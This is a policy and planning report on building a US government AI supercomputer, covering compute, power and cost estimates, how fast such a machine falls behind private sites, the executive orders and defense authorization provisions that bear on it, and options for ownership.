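Utilization is the least certain input. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that developers have to work hard just to keep it steady, because chips keep getting faster and each run is split among more of them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training run took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Leaked figures put the run at 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and an A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, which implies a utilization of 31 to 35%. That range is not independent evidence, because Epoch AI worked out its estimate from the hardware and the duration, so it must have assumed a utilization. A new government team could well do worse. At 25% instead of 35%, the agency would lose as much computing as if it had left 29,000 of its 100,000 GPUs unused.

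Training for longer seems like the cheapest way to get more operations, but methods improve during the run, and the run can't use most of the improvements. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) argues that faster progress in methods therefore leads companies to shorten their runs. A planner whose run would take 300 days to reach the target should probably buy more chips or choose a smaller model.

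The final run is also only part of the computing a developer needs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024 most of the research share went to experiments, not to final training runs. Developers use those experiments to choose the recipe for the final run, and skipping them is risky. Transformer recounts that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some suspected that it lacked their improvements in method. An agency that has a proven recipe from a company can size its machine for the final run. If it wants to develop its own methods, it should plan for at least twice as many operations.

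### Power and the electricity bill

Facility power follows from the number of chips:

facility power = chips × watts per chip, including its share of the server × overhead

The overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. A B200 can draw up to 1,000 watts, so it is tempting to multiply by 100,000 and write down 100 megawatts. But a GPU needs a server around it, with ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU B200 server at a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.79 kilowatts per GPU. For overhead, Epoch AI multiplies by about 1.2 at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 elsewhere unless it has better evidence. With the lower figure:

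100,000 × 1.79 kilowatts × 1.2 ≈ 215 megawatts

The higher one gives 250 megawatts. Storage and the switches that connect the servers add a little to both figures. Estimates of 140 to 200 megawatts for a cluster of this size, or 65% to 93% of the 215 megawatts, are reasonable as an average because servers seldom all draw their maximum at once. They are too low for the grid connection and the cooling plant, which must handle the peak.

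An average draw of 140 to 200 megawatts uses 1.2 to 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs the agency about $100 million to $140 million a year. Eight cents is a plausible price for a large industrial customer, but the price varies a good deal by region, and each additional cent adds $12 million to $18 million to the yearly bill.

Electricity is a large expense for a laboratory, but it is small next to the cost of the hardware. If the facility costs $6 billion, spread over five years, that is $1.2 billion a year, or $100 million a month. A month of idle chips therefore wastes roughly as much money as a year of electricity costs. An agency should pay more for power that is available sooner if the chips would otherwise sit idle.

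### What the machine costs

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has proposed a supercomputing center with 100,000 GPUs. Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the laboratory expects the first phase to need at least $6 billion over 18 months, mostly from private investors. If $6 billion covered all 100,000 GPUs along with their buildings and cooling, the price would be $60,000 per GPU. At that price, the Pentagon's proposed $29.5 billion for AI computing would buy about 490,000 GPUs, which would need a little over a gigawatt of power.

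Both figures are rough. The laboratory gave $6 billion as the minimum for the first phase alone, and Smith does not report how many of the GPUs that phase includes. If it included half of them, the price would be $120,000 per GPU and the Pentagon's money would buy about 245,000. The Pentagon may also have to pay for land, secure buildings, staff and software out of the same sum, leaving less for chips. However, it could get more computing power for its money by buying later. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the performance buyers get per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. That growth was uneven. Performance per dollar barely improved through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over the market. An agency that spends its budget just before a new generation arrives therefore gets much less computing power than the average growth rate suggests.

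Amazon's New Carlisle campus provides an independent check from a private site. Epoch AI put its capital cost at $35 billion when it had about 1.1 gigawatts of power and computing power equal to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the generation before Blackwell. At that rate of about $32 million per megawatt, the 215-megawatt example would cost $6.8 billion, or $68,000 per GPU, and $29.5 billion would buy about 430,000 GPUs. Scaling by computing power instead gives $11.4 billion for the example, because New Carlisle cost $50,000 per H100 equivalent and one B200 is as fast as about 2.3 H100s. The two estimates differ because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which have a different price and do less work per watt. A planner can defend any estimate from $6 billion to $11 billion, and Argonne's figure is at the bottom of that range.

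### Comparison with the largest private runs and sites

The example run would be larger than any whose size is publicly known. Epoch AI puts the largest of those, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's data, puts the highest power draw of any run at just over 100 megawatts.

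These records make the example look better than it is, because companies have mostly stopped publishing such figures and the list has few models from after mid-2025. For models without published details, Epoch AI infers the operations from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run of late 2026 would be about 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times the example. Nobody outside the companies knows whether such a run has taken place, and Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is a reason to doubt it.

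Outsiders can observe sites more easily than training runs because satellites can photograph cooling equipment. Epoch AI measures sites in H100 equivalents, which are multiples of one H100 chip's peak performance. The table compares the example machine, at about 227,000 H100 equivalents, with four private sites. IT power is the electricity for the computing hardware alone, excluding cooling.

| Site | Status | IT power | H100 equivalents |
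|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 B200s | Worked example | 179 MW | 227,000 |
| Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | Operating | 824 MW | about 1.0 million, as projected in June |
| New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | Operating | 1,037 MW | about 820,000, as projected in June |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | Operating | 946 MW | 1.5 million |
| Hyperion (Meta) | Under construction, due 2028 | 1,632 MW | 3.7 million |

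The power figures come from Epoch AI's November ranking, and about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The computing capacity figure for Abilene is Epoch AI's June forecast for November 1, and the one for New Carlisle is its forecast for June 21. Colossus 2 has nearly twice New Carlisle's computing capacity but uses less electricity. A comparison of a government site with a private one by megawatts alone can therefore be off by a factor of two.

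*Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, in Tom's Hardware, gives the Abilene campus's size as 1.2 gigawatts. Overhead explains most of the difference from the 824-megawatt figure, which covers only computing hardware. Multiplying 824 megawatts by an overhead factor of 1.4 gives about 1.15 gigawatts. The example's 215 megawatts, which also includes overhead, is less than a fifth of Abilene's total.

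The example facility has about 15% of the computing power of Colossus 2. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one 100-day training run at 35% utilization, the run would use about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an upper limit because companies usually divide a site among several jobs. Companies also have more than one site. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing equal to 1.7 million H100s and Google DeepMind 1.6 million, each about seven times the example, and that OpenAI's total had quadrupled two years in a row.

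Forecasts go much higher, but they deserve some caution. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) predicted that a single training run would use a 2-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. Five gigawatts would power about 2.3 million B200s, 23 times as many as in the example. Anthropic made the forecast in a paper urging the government to speed up permits, so it had a reason to favor high numbers. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is due to reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts with cooling. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a 5-gigawatt site not yet started is unlikely to be running in 2028, though a company could still connect several campuses for one run. An agency that wants a machine on the scale of late 2026 should plan for about a gigawatt,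 and one that wants to match 2028 should plan for two to three.

### How fast a fixed machine falls behind

Take a machine that equals the largest private one on the day it starts, and suppose that the private frontier grows k-fold a year. After t years the machine's share of the frontier is 1/k^t. It reaches a tenth when k^t = 10, so:

years until the machine is at a tenth = ln 10 / ln k

The result depends on what k measures, and current data support several values.

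| What grows | k per year | Years to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Spending on runs × performance per dollar, 2025 estimate | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Record computing capacity of one site, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Record IT power of one site, since mid-2024 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| From Colossus 2 now to Hyperion in January 2028 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The fivefold rate is the most direct measure of training runs, but Epoch AI found that about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer runs rather than bigger machines. Runs can't keep getting longer, for the reason Redwood Research gives. Without that third (on a logarithmic scale), the rate drops to about 2.9, and a machine takes a little over two years to fall to a tenth. Redwood Research reached 3.5 by multiplying 2.6-fold growth in spending by 1.35-fold growth in performance per dollar. The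 last row uses only sites already operating or under construction, so it misses anything companies haven't yet announced. Two years is a sensible figure for planning, since three is optimistic.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. Computing capacity grows faster because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. This matters for design because an agency that keeps its power supply but replaces the chips with every generation falls behind the record only as fast as power grows. Its site would take almost three years to fall to a tenth of the record computing capacity, compared with less than two if it kept the original chips.

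A machine that starts below the frontier falls to a tenth of it sooner. If it starts at a share s of the frontier, and the frontier grows k-fold a year, this takes ln(10s) / ln k years. The example machine starts at 15% of Colossus 2, so at 3.3-fold annual growth it would fall below a tenth in about four months. Based on the sites that Epoch AI expected in June, that would not happen until November 2027, when a campus in Cedar Rapids is due to reach 3.5 million H100 equivalents.

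Companies already plan around how quickly chips improve. In early 2026 OpenAI dropped a 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene. Failed financing talks and a winter outage got most of the attention, but Tom's Hardware also cites a report that power for the expansion was about a year away. By then Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, would be on sale, and OpenAI would have been filling a new building with previous-generation Blackwell chips. An agency that orders its chips when construction starts would make the same mistake. If construction takes two years and chips keep improving at the recent rate of 49% a year, buying them at the end instead gets the agency about 2.2 times the performance for the same money.

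### When the need is fine-tuning or inference

Everything above assumes that the agency trains a large model from scratch. Many agencies would rather fine-tune a finished model, which means adapting it to their own material. The same formula applies, but with far fewer tokens. Training all the weights of a trillion-weight dense model on 10 billion tokens of agency documents takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 B200s at 35% utilization would finish in about 21 hours. Memory sets the minimum number of GPUs. Standard training stores about 16 bytes for each weight, or 16 terabytes in all, which fills the memory of about 90 GPUs. Methods that train only a small add-on to the model need far less memory. Reinforcement learning needs more computation, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task before the system can reward the good ones.

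Inference takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because the weights are not being corrected. But the number of operations is a poor guide to how many chips an agency needs, because a GPU has to read all the weights that a token uses in order to write it. A dense model with 100 billion weights in 4-bit form occupies 50 gigabytes. A B200 reads 8 terabytes per second, so a single user gets at most 160 tokens per second, and the chip uses less than half a percent of its arithmetic capacity. Serving many users at once raises that percentage, since each reading of the weights then produces a token for every user.

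If 10,000 analysts each use 10 million tokens a day on this model, mostly through software agents that read long documents, they use an average of about 1.2 million tokens per second in total. At peak 4-bit speed, 26 GPUs could handle that. At a more realistic 5% of peak speed, and with four times the average demand in the busiest hour, the agency would need about 2,000 GPUs and 4 to 5 megawatts. That is a fiftieth of the training example, and the GPUs don't all have to be in one place.

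The Department of Energy wants to serve its scientists trillions of tokens per minute. By the same method, serving just one trillion per minute with the same 100-billion-weight model would take more than a million B200s, even at 35% of peak 4-bit speed. That is over twice as many as $29.5 billion would buy. The goal is realistic only if nearly all those tokens are input that the system has already processed and stored, or if the scientists mostly use much smaller models.

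Buyers of inference machines should compare tokens served per dollar on the models they expect to run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in operations grew 2.6-fold. New chips have improved more in memory and chip-to-chip links than their arithmetic speeds suggest, so an old chip loses value for inference faster than comparing FLOP would indicate.

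Aging hardware is still less of a problem for inference than for training, because software and models improve too. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. A cluster that can serve 10,000 analysts this year can probably serve many more next year at the same quality. If the analysts insist on the newest models, the cluster may run out of memory before it runs out of computing power. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, is already too big for an eight-GPU B200 server, which has 1.44 terabytes of memory.

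## Obtaining a mandate: memoranda, executive orders and statutes

An agency needs legal authority and money to build an AI computer. Since October 2024, two presidents have issued half a dozen documents that bear on government AI computing, but none of them provides money. A president can order officials to make plans, set deadlines for them, and have them lease out federal land under existing laws. Only Congress can appropriate money or give an agency new powers.

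### What each instrument can do

An executive order is a directive from the president to officials of the executive branch. Each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register and cites the authority behind it, as Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* explains. A national security memorandum binds officials in much the same way, but the president does not have to publish it, and part of it is often secret. The 2024 memorandum on AI came with a classified annex, and its 2026 replacement called for another within 90 days. Outsiders may therefore know only part of what a president has told the agencies to build. A later president can cancel either kind of document with a single sentence.

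Two standard clauses near the end of these documents limit their force considerably. One makes the whole text "subject to the availability of appropriations", so officials are excused from any task they have no money for. The other denies everyone outside the government any right to enforce the text in court, so a company that hires staff because an order set a June deadline for a site can't sue if the government misses it.

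Land is the main asset a president can offer without a new law, but the power to offer it still comes from Congress. The military leases land under 10 U.S.C. 2667, and the Department of Energy does so under its own statutes. When President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find sites for AI data centers, he also told each secretary to determine, site by site, whether the law allowed a lease.

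A cabinet secretary's strategy binds only that secretary's department, and a White House action plan isn't binding until someone turns it into an order, a contract or a law. Congress works mainly through authorization acts and appropriations acts. An authorization act, such as the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, creates programs and sets conditions on them, but agencies usually can't spend anything on those programs until an appropriations act provides the money.

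### Biden's memorandum and land order

The first document, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, dates from October 24, 2024. In it, Biden (2024) told the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they plan, build or renovate computing facilities. They were also to design and build, "where appropriate", facilities that could use frontier AI for science and intelligence analysis.

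An agency could satisfy the first instruction by holding a meeting, and the second specified no size, date or budget. The Energy Department interpreted the second broadly. Its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* lists designing and building large-scale facilities among the department's new tasks, without the words "where appropriate". The department did get one computing task with a deadline, a pilot project due by April 22, 2025, to test how well models train and run when the data and machines stay at several sites. The memorandum did not require a public report on the pilot, so outsiders had little to check.

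On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, the White House's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It concerned private data centers on federal land, and only those able to train a model at or near the state of the art. The schedule was very tight:

- By February 28, 2025, the Defense and Energy Departments would each identify at least three sites, if possible.
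- By March 31 they would open a competition, with 30 days for companies to bid.
- By June 30 they would announce the winners.
- The winners would aim to start construction by January 1, 2026, and to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

The winners would own the data centers and pay for everything, including the agencies' environmental reviews and the fair market value of the land. They also had to buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, and sign an agreement letting the government's AI Safety Institute help evaluate the models on the site. They had to plan to offer spare computing to startups and to use some American-made chips.

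The schedule slipped almost at once. The Energy Department offered four sites to companies in July 2025, when it should already have chosen the winners. President Trump revoked the order that month, 190 days after Biden signed it, but did not rescind Biden's memorandum until June 2026.

### The July 2025 permitting order and the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), ended Biden's land program. Its fourth section revokes Executive Order 14141, including the clean power rule, the testing agreement and the other conditions. But Trump kept the policy of opening federal land. He told the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites, and told the Secretary of Defense to lease military land competitively "as and when" the secretary thinks it necessary or desirable. He set dates for several environmental review tasks but none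 for offering land.

The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. At the rate in the sizing example, 100 megawatts could power about 47,000 B200 GPUs, far below frontier scale in late 2026. The threshold still excludes most of what agencies need for inference. For example, the 5-megawatt cluster that could serve 10,000 analysts would not count as a data center project.

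Trump also told the Secretary of Commerce to launch an initiative to support large projects with loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. He set no deadline, and the other agencies only had to list existing support.

The military has used its freedom to lease. According to Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026), the Army has chosen developers for planned data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and is pursuing others at Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. It expects the Fort Bliss center to be operating in 2027. Private companies will operate the Army sites, and the Army will get part of the computing power in return. The Air Force is also opening land at five bases.

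The AI Action Plan came out in the same month as the permitting order but lacked its legal force, although news reports sometimes treat the two as equals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) describes the plan as a policy agenda that identifies nearly a hundred federal actions. For example, the plan's recommendation to invest in AI for science had no legal force until Trump signed an order on the subject about four months later.

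### The Genesis Mission order

That order is Executive Order 14363, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, dated November 24, 2025. It makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for setting up and operating the mission's platform, and its deadlines run for a year.

| Due | What the Secretary of Energy must do |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
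| February 22 | Identify the computing, storage and networks already available from government and industry |
| March 24 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely |
| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| August 21 | "Seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge, subject to available appropriations |
| November 24 | Report to the president on progress, partnerships and any further legal powers needed |

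The department moved quickly on the early items. By February 2026 it had identified 26 challenges, six more than required, and had already announced 24 companies as partners, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, promised results that year on AI supercomputers, and Lux is now operating. He told FedScoop that a program needs a balance of mission, team, infrastructure and budget, but declined to say how much this one would cost.

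None of the tasks in the table requires the department to build a computer. The February task is an inventory, to which the secretary may add ideas for partnerships and improvements. The August task required the secretary only to try, and only if there was money, which is a weaker requirement than most accounts of the order suggest. The November report goes to the president, and the order does not require the department to publish it. The order remains in force, and Trump built on it in June 2026 by telling the Energy Department to develop national security uses of AI through the mission.

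### The Pentagon's strategy and the June 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, issued under the department's secondary name (Department of War, 2026), sets many short deadlines. Offices had 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data and seven days to justify refusing a request for it. Seven showcase projects, none of them a computing facility, had to give a first demonstration within six months. The strategy promises "substantial resources" for compute but gives no date, amount or responsible official. It relies on the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing, and on the Genesis platform. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs ‘AI-First’ Military Strategy* reported that the plans could include data centers on bases. The department then asked for computing of its own in its fiscal 2027 budget request, so it evidently no longer considered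 private investment sufficient.

The strategy also set a deadline that depended on hardware nobody had bought. Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release and leading models available at every classification level. In May the NSA, which is part of his department, ran into the chip shortage on the classified networks, which an order to move faster could not fix.

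On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), now the most important presidential document for anyone who wants a classified AI facility. It gave the president's science adviser and the budget director 90 days, until September 3, to develop a roadmap for giving every national security agency adequate access to advanced computing. They had to work with the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA. The roadmap "should include" commissioning high-security AI computing facilities, again subject to appropriations. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the roadmap.

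The memorandum still only calls for a roadmap, but a facility in that roadmap can enter the budget much more directly than one that an agency only had to "consider" under the 2024 text, because the budget director's office assembles the president's yearly request to Congress. The memorandum doesn't settle who should own these facilities. Its general policy is to adapt commercial or open-source technology, and to develop AI inside the government where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

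Executive Order 14409, from the same week, is easy to confuse with the memorandum. The order's first tasks were due on July 2 and concern the cybersecurity of defense and other national security systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The order that renamed AI

In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but doesn't change statutes or require agencies to alter earlier orders, contracts or grants. BusinessToday's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order defines the new term by the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence,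 so the legal meaning stays the same for now. The June memorandum also uses that definition.

The change gives no agency a new task or power in computing, but it does make documents harder to find. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still using "AI" in December, so anyone searching for solicitations or budget lines should try both terms. Trump also told his science adviser to propose a definition for Congress to enact, and to assess whether it should replace the current one. If Congress made that replacement, laws written for "artificial intelligence" might cover more or fewer systems.

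### How the two administrations differ

Biden and Trump agree on more than their language suggests. Both describe AI as a race the United States must win, both offer federal land, and both expect companies to build and own most of the data centers. Biden's land order was in some ways harder on business because companies had to bear every cost, while Trump's permitting order offers them financial help and shorter reviews.

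Biden's and Trump's policies differ most clearly in the conditions they set. Biden wanted developers to use clean power, meet high labor standards, follow security rules and let the government evaluate their models. Trump dropped those conditions for data centers on federal land, but his administration makes heavy demands on companies that sell AI to national security agencies. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no supplier can switch off a system the military depends on, or materially change it without approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head may grant waivers of up to a year. Hegseth's strategy adds the "any lawful use" clause that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

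Civil liberties are another point of dispute. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump's memorandum has no such framework. The new memorandum does require agencies to respect constitutional rights and holds commanders responsible for doing so, but EPIC complains that it gives them little idea how. That seems fair based on the published text, though the classified annex may contain more.

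These differences matter less than one would expect for a government-owned machine. Biden told agencies to build where appropriate and Trump told officials to draw up a roadmap, but neither president could fund the result.

### Deadlines without money

Firm deadlines in these documents nearly always apply to inexpensive tasks, such as lists, reviews and plans. Expensive tasks have softer wording, such as "where appropriate", "seek to demonstrate" or "should include". An agency can therefore meet most of its deadlines without acquiring any new chips. The Genesis Mission looked much like this from outside in its first months, when its challenges and partners were in place but its cost was undisclosed.

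Biden's land order avoided the problem by making companies pay. That works for private data centers, which earn money from customers, but it can't produce a machine that the government owns and uses for weapons work.

Presidential mandates also tend to be shorter than construction projects. Frontier took four years, a full presidential term. Biden's land order lasted about six months and his memorandum about nineteen. An agency that starts a machine on presidential authority alone should expect to defend it to the next president. A funded program with its own statute is harder to stop.

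An unfunded directive can still justify staff time for a design and a cost estimate, and it can settle which agency leads. The Energy Secretary can also use the yearly Genesis report to formally ask for new powers. An official who receives an unfunded directive should have a budget request ready before the planning deadline, because the plan doesn't come with money to carry it out.

### What Congress has required

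Congress can back its instructions with penalties. For example, the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act limits the funds available for a military command-and-control program until the Secretary of Defense delivers a framework for guiding its investments. No executive order on AI computing has included a comparable penalty.

The act has no such clause for AI computing and generally requires little in that area. Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The most relevant part is section 1531, which amends a roadmap for high-performance computing that Congress had required a year earlier. Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* describes a committee version that would have extended the roadmap to both government-owned machines and rented cloud computing, with comprehensive assessments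 for any data center on a base. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a more modest enacted section, which requires the secretary to ensure that data centers planned for bases take account of energy and usage requirements.

Other sections affect what a government machine may run, and how:

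- Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That appears to rule out Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, unless the secretary grants a waiver for purposes such as research or evaluation.
- Section 1533 sets up a team to write department-wide standards for testing and buying AI models.
- Section 1534 creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can train and try out AI.
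- Section 1535 creates a committee on advanced AI, which must identify the resources that the department will need.
- Section 6603 calls for testing standards for publicly available models that the intelligence agencies use on classified systems.

The act also authorizes defense AI institutes that would offer shared access to compute, according to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*. None of the provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes requires the department to build a frontier-scale facility.

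The fiscal 2027 versions of the National Defense Authorization Act, H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate, were still bills in early December 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds the House version more favorable to industry. The Senate version relies more on reporting requirements and on travel restrictions for officials who miss their objectives. Draft text from the House Armed Services Committee would create a program for reporting AI incidents and a policy for buying quantum computers, neither of which adds AI computing capacity. The House provision that matters most for computing capacity would restrict it. Federal News Network reports that the provision could derail the Army's data center projects. Congress gave the Army the power to lease land for these projects and can narrow that power regardless of the permitting order.

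## Choosing who owns and operates the facility

An agency with a mandate but no appropriation can still get a machine if someone else pays for it. Whoever pays will want something in return, such as part of the computing power, a long lease or a long contract, so the agency should not judge an offer on price alone. It should also ask who holds title, who gets priority in a crisis, who loses money as the chips become outdated, and what remains when the contract ends.

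Ownership doesn't settle who runs the machine. A national laboratory can just as well operate one that a company has partly paid for.

### Buying the facility outright

The Department of Defense wants to buy AI data centers of its own. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the department's $29.5 billion AI Arsenal proposal as a set of data centers at several sites, all accredited for highly classified intelligence work, and the first GPUs and supercomputers to fill them. The department says it wants to stop funding scattered clusters, and an official argued that government-owned infrastructure would "maximize federal buying power". Large orders probably lower the price of buildings and servers, but they help less with GPUs while Nvidia can sell every one it makes.

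A purchase gives the agency the most control. The agency holds title and has no commercial customers to displace in a crisis. It can move the machine onto a classified network without permission from a landlord or lender. When the chips age, the agency still has them, along with the building and the power connection.

In exchange, the government bears the whole loss in value as its hardware ages. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, computing power that costs $100 today will cost about $67 next year, $30 in three years and $14 in five. The Pentagon plans to build the data centers and buy their first GPUs at the same time. If the chips arrive before the buildings are ready, they will lose value while sitting unused.

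Whether buying saves money depends mostly on how busy the machine is. Argonne's plan implies a price of $60,000 per GPU. Spread over five years, with about $1,200 a year added for electricity, that comes to about $13,200 a year, or $1.51 for every hour of the year, before staff and maintenance. If a cloud company charged $3 an hour (an assumed price, and secure capacity may well cost more), buying would be cheaper once the GPUs were busy more than half the time. Buying would therefore save money for a laboratory with a long queue of jobs, but not for an agency that keeps a cluster mainly for emergencies.

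### Sharing a machine with its vendor

Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the only operating machine the new arrangements have produced. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes it as the first of two supercomputers in a $1 billion deal between the Department of Energy and AMD. The second, Discovery, is due for delivery in 2028.

According to Amir, AMD supplies the processors, GPUs, networking and software for Lux, and part of the funding. The computer maker HPE built the system. Oak Ridge operates it and gives its users access to Orion, a storage system of more than 600 petabytes that the laboratory originally built for Frontier. When the department announced the deal in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the department would host the machines, the companies would provide the hardware and capital spending, and both sides would share the computing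 power. Neither side appears to have published how they divide the $1 billion.

About half of Lux's time goes to AMD, which can sell it. AMD's share is 1.75 million node-hours a year, or 14 million GPU-hours at eight GPUs per node. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would be worth $28 million a year, or $140 million over five years. Before agreeing to a split, an agency should compare the value of the vendor's time with the value of the vendor's contribution. If the contribution is worth less, the agency would do better to pay the full price and keep all of the machine's time.

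The vendor can also gain in ways that the calculation doesn't include. Scientists at Oak Ridge will adapt their programs to AMD's chips and software, which helps AMD compete with Nvidia. In AMD's announcement, Thomas Zacharia, a senior vice president, describes Lux as supporting "an open, sovereign AI stack". An agency can reasonably ask a vendor to pay for these benefits.

Sharing spreads the loss from obsolescence, since AMD's half loses value as quickly as the government's. But if AMD has sold its half to commercial customers, the department needs a written right to displace them in a crisis, and the agreement has to specify who compensates them. It should also specify who owns the hardware after the last year of shared use. These terms are not public for Lux.

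Argonne National Laboratory made a similar deal with Nvidia and Oracle in October 2025 for two machines called Equinox and Solstice. In mid-2026 the lab's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both as planned.

### Private money on laboratory land

The partners had announced that Solstice would have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities how to build and finance a center with the same number of GPUs and Nvidia as its anchor partner. This center is probably Solstice, or something very close to it, with a new financing plan.

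Argonne wants to avoid most taxpayer funding. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that the laboratory invited organizations to use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve capacity, and that those without much capital could offer equipment, software or services instead. Smith adds that Argonne expects to need a long-term partnership with at least one infrastructure or integration company, and that it asked how a consortium of universities and medical centers might work. The request for information was market research, so a competition would have to follow before anyone could win an award.

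Argonne had already been on a list of possible sites for private AI facilities. In an April 2025 request for information, the Department of Energy (DOE) proposed giving companies land through either a long-term ground lease or an easement (a right to use land for a particular purpose). Under a ground lease, the company typically owns the building during the lease while the government keeps the land. If the new center worked that way, the laboratory would be both the company's landlord and one of its customers.

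The difficulty is finding enough paying customers. Suppose investors put in $6 billion, want it back over five years with a 10% return, and pay $120 million a year for electricity. They would need about $1.7 billion a year in revenue. A center with 100,000 GPUs that sells 80% of its hours would have to charge about $2.40 per GPU-hour. If scientists got half the machine free, the other half would have to bring in about $4.90 per GPU-hour. These prices leave out staff and maintenance, and the $6 billion is a minimum.

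A private campus in Ohio shows how developers usually solve this problem. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that SB Energy would build, own and operate data centers on and around the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, and that OpenAI would lease them for 20 years. Investors therefore know who will pay the rent, and Nvidia is providing credit support for the land, power and building shells of the first 4.25 gigawatts. Argonne has a chip supplier but has not publicly identified a comparable tenant. The Department of Energy could become the tenant by reserving capacity for many years, but taxpayers would then be paying for the center after all.

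Responses were due on August 21. In its response, CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organizations, asked for an affordable tier for researchers and students, simple accounts, training, and a way for groups of smaller institutions to reserve capacity together. These are sensible requests from the people the center is meant to serve, but an affordable tier makes the financing harder because it raises prices for other users.

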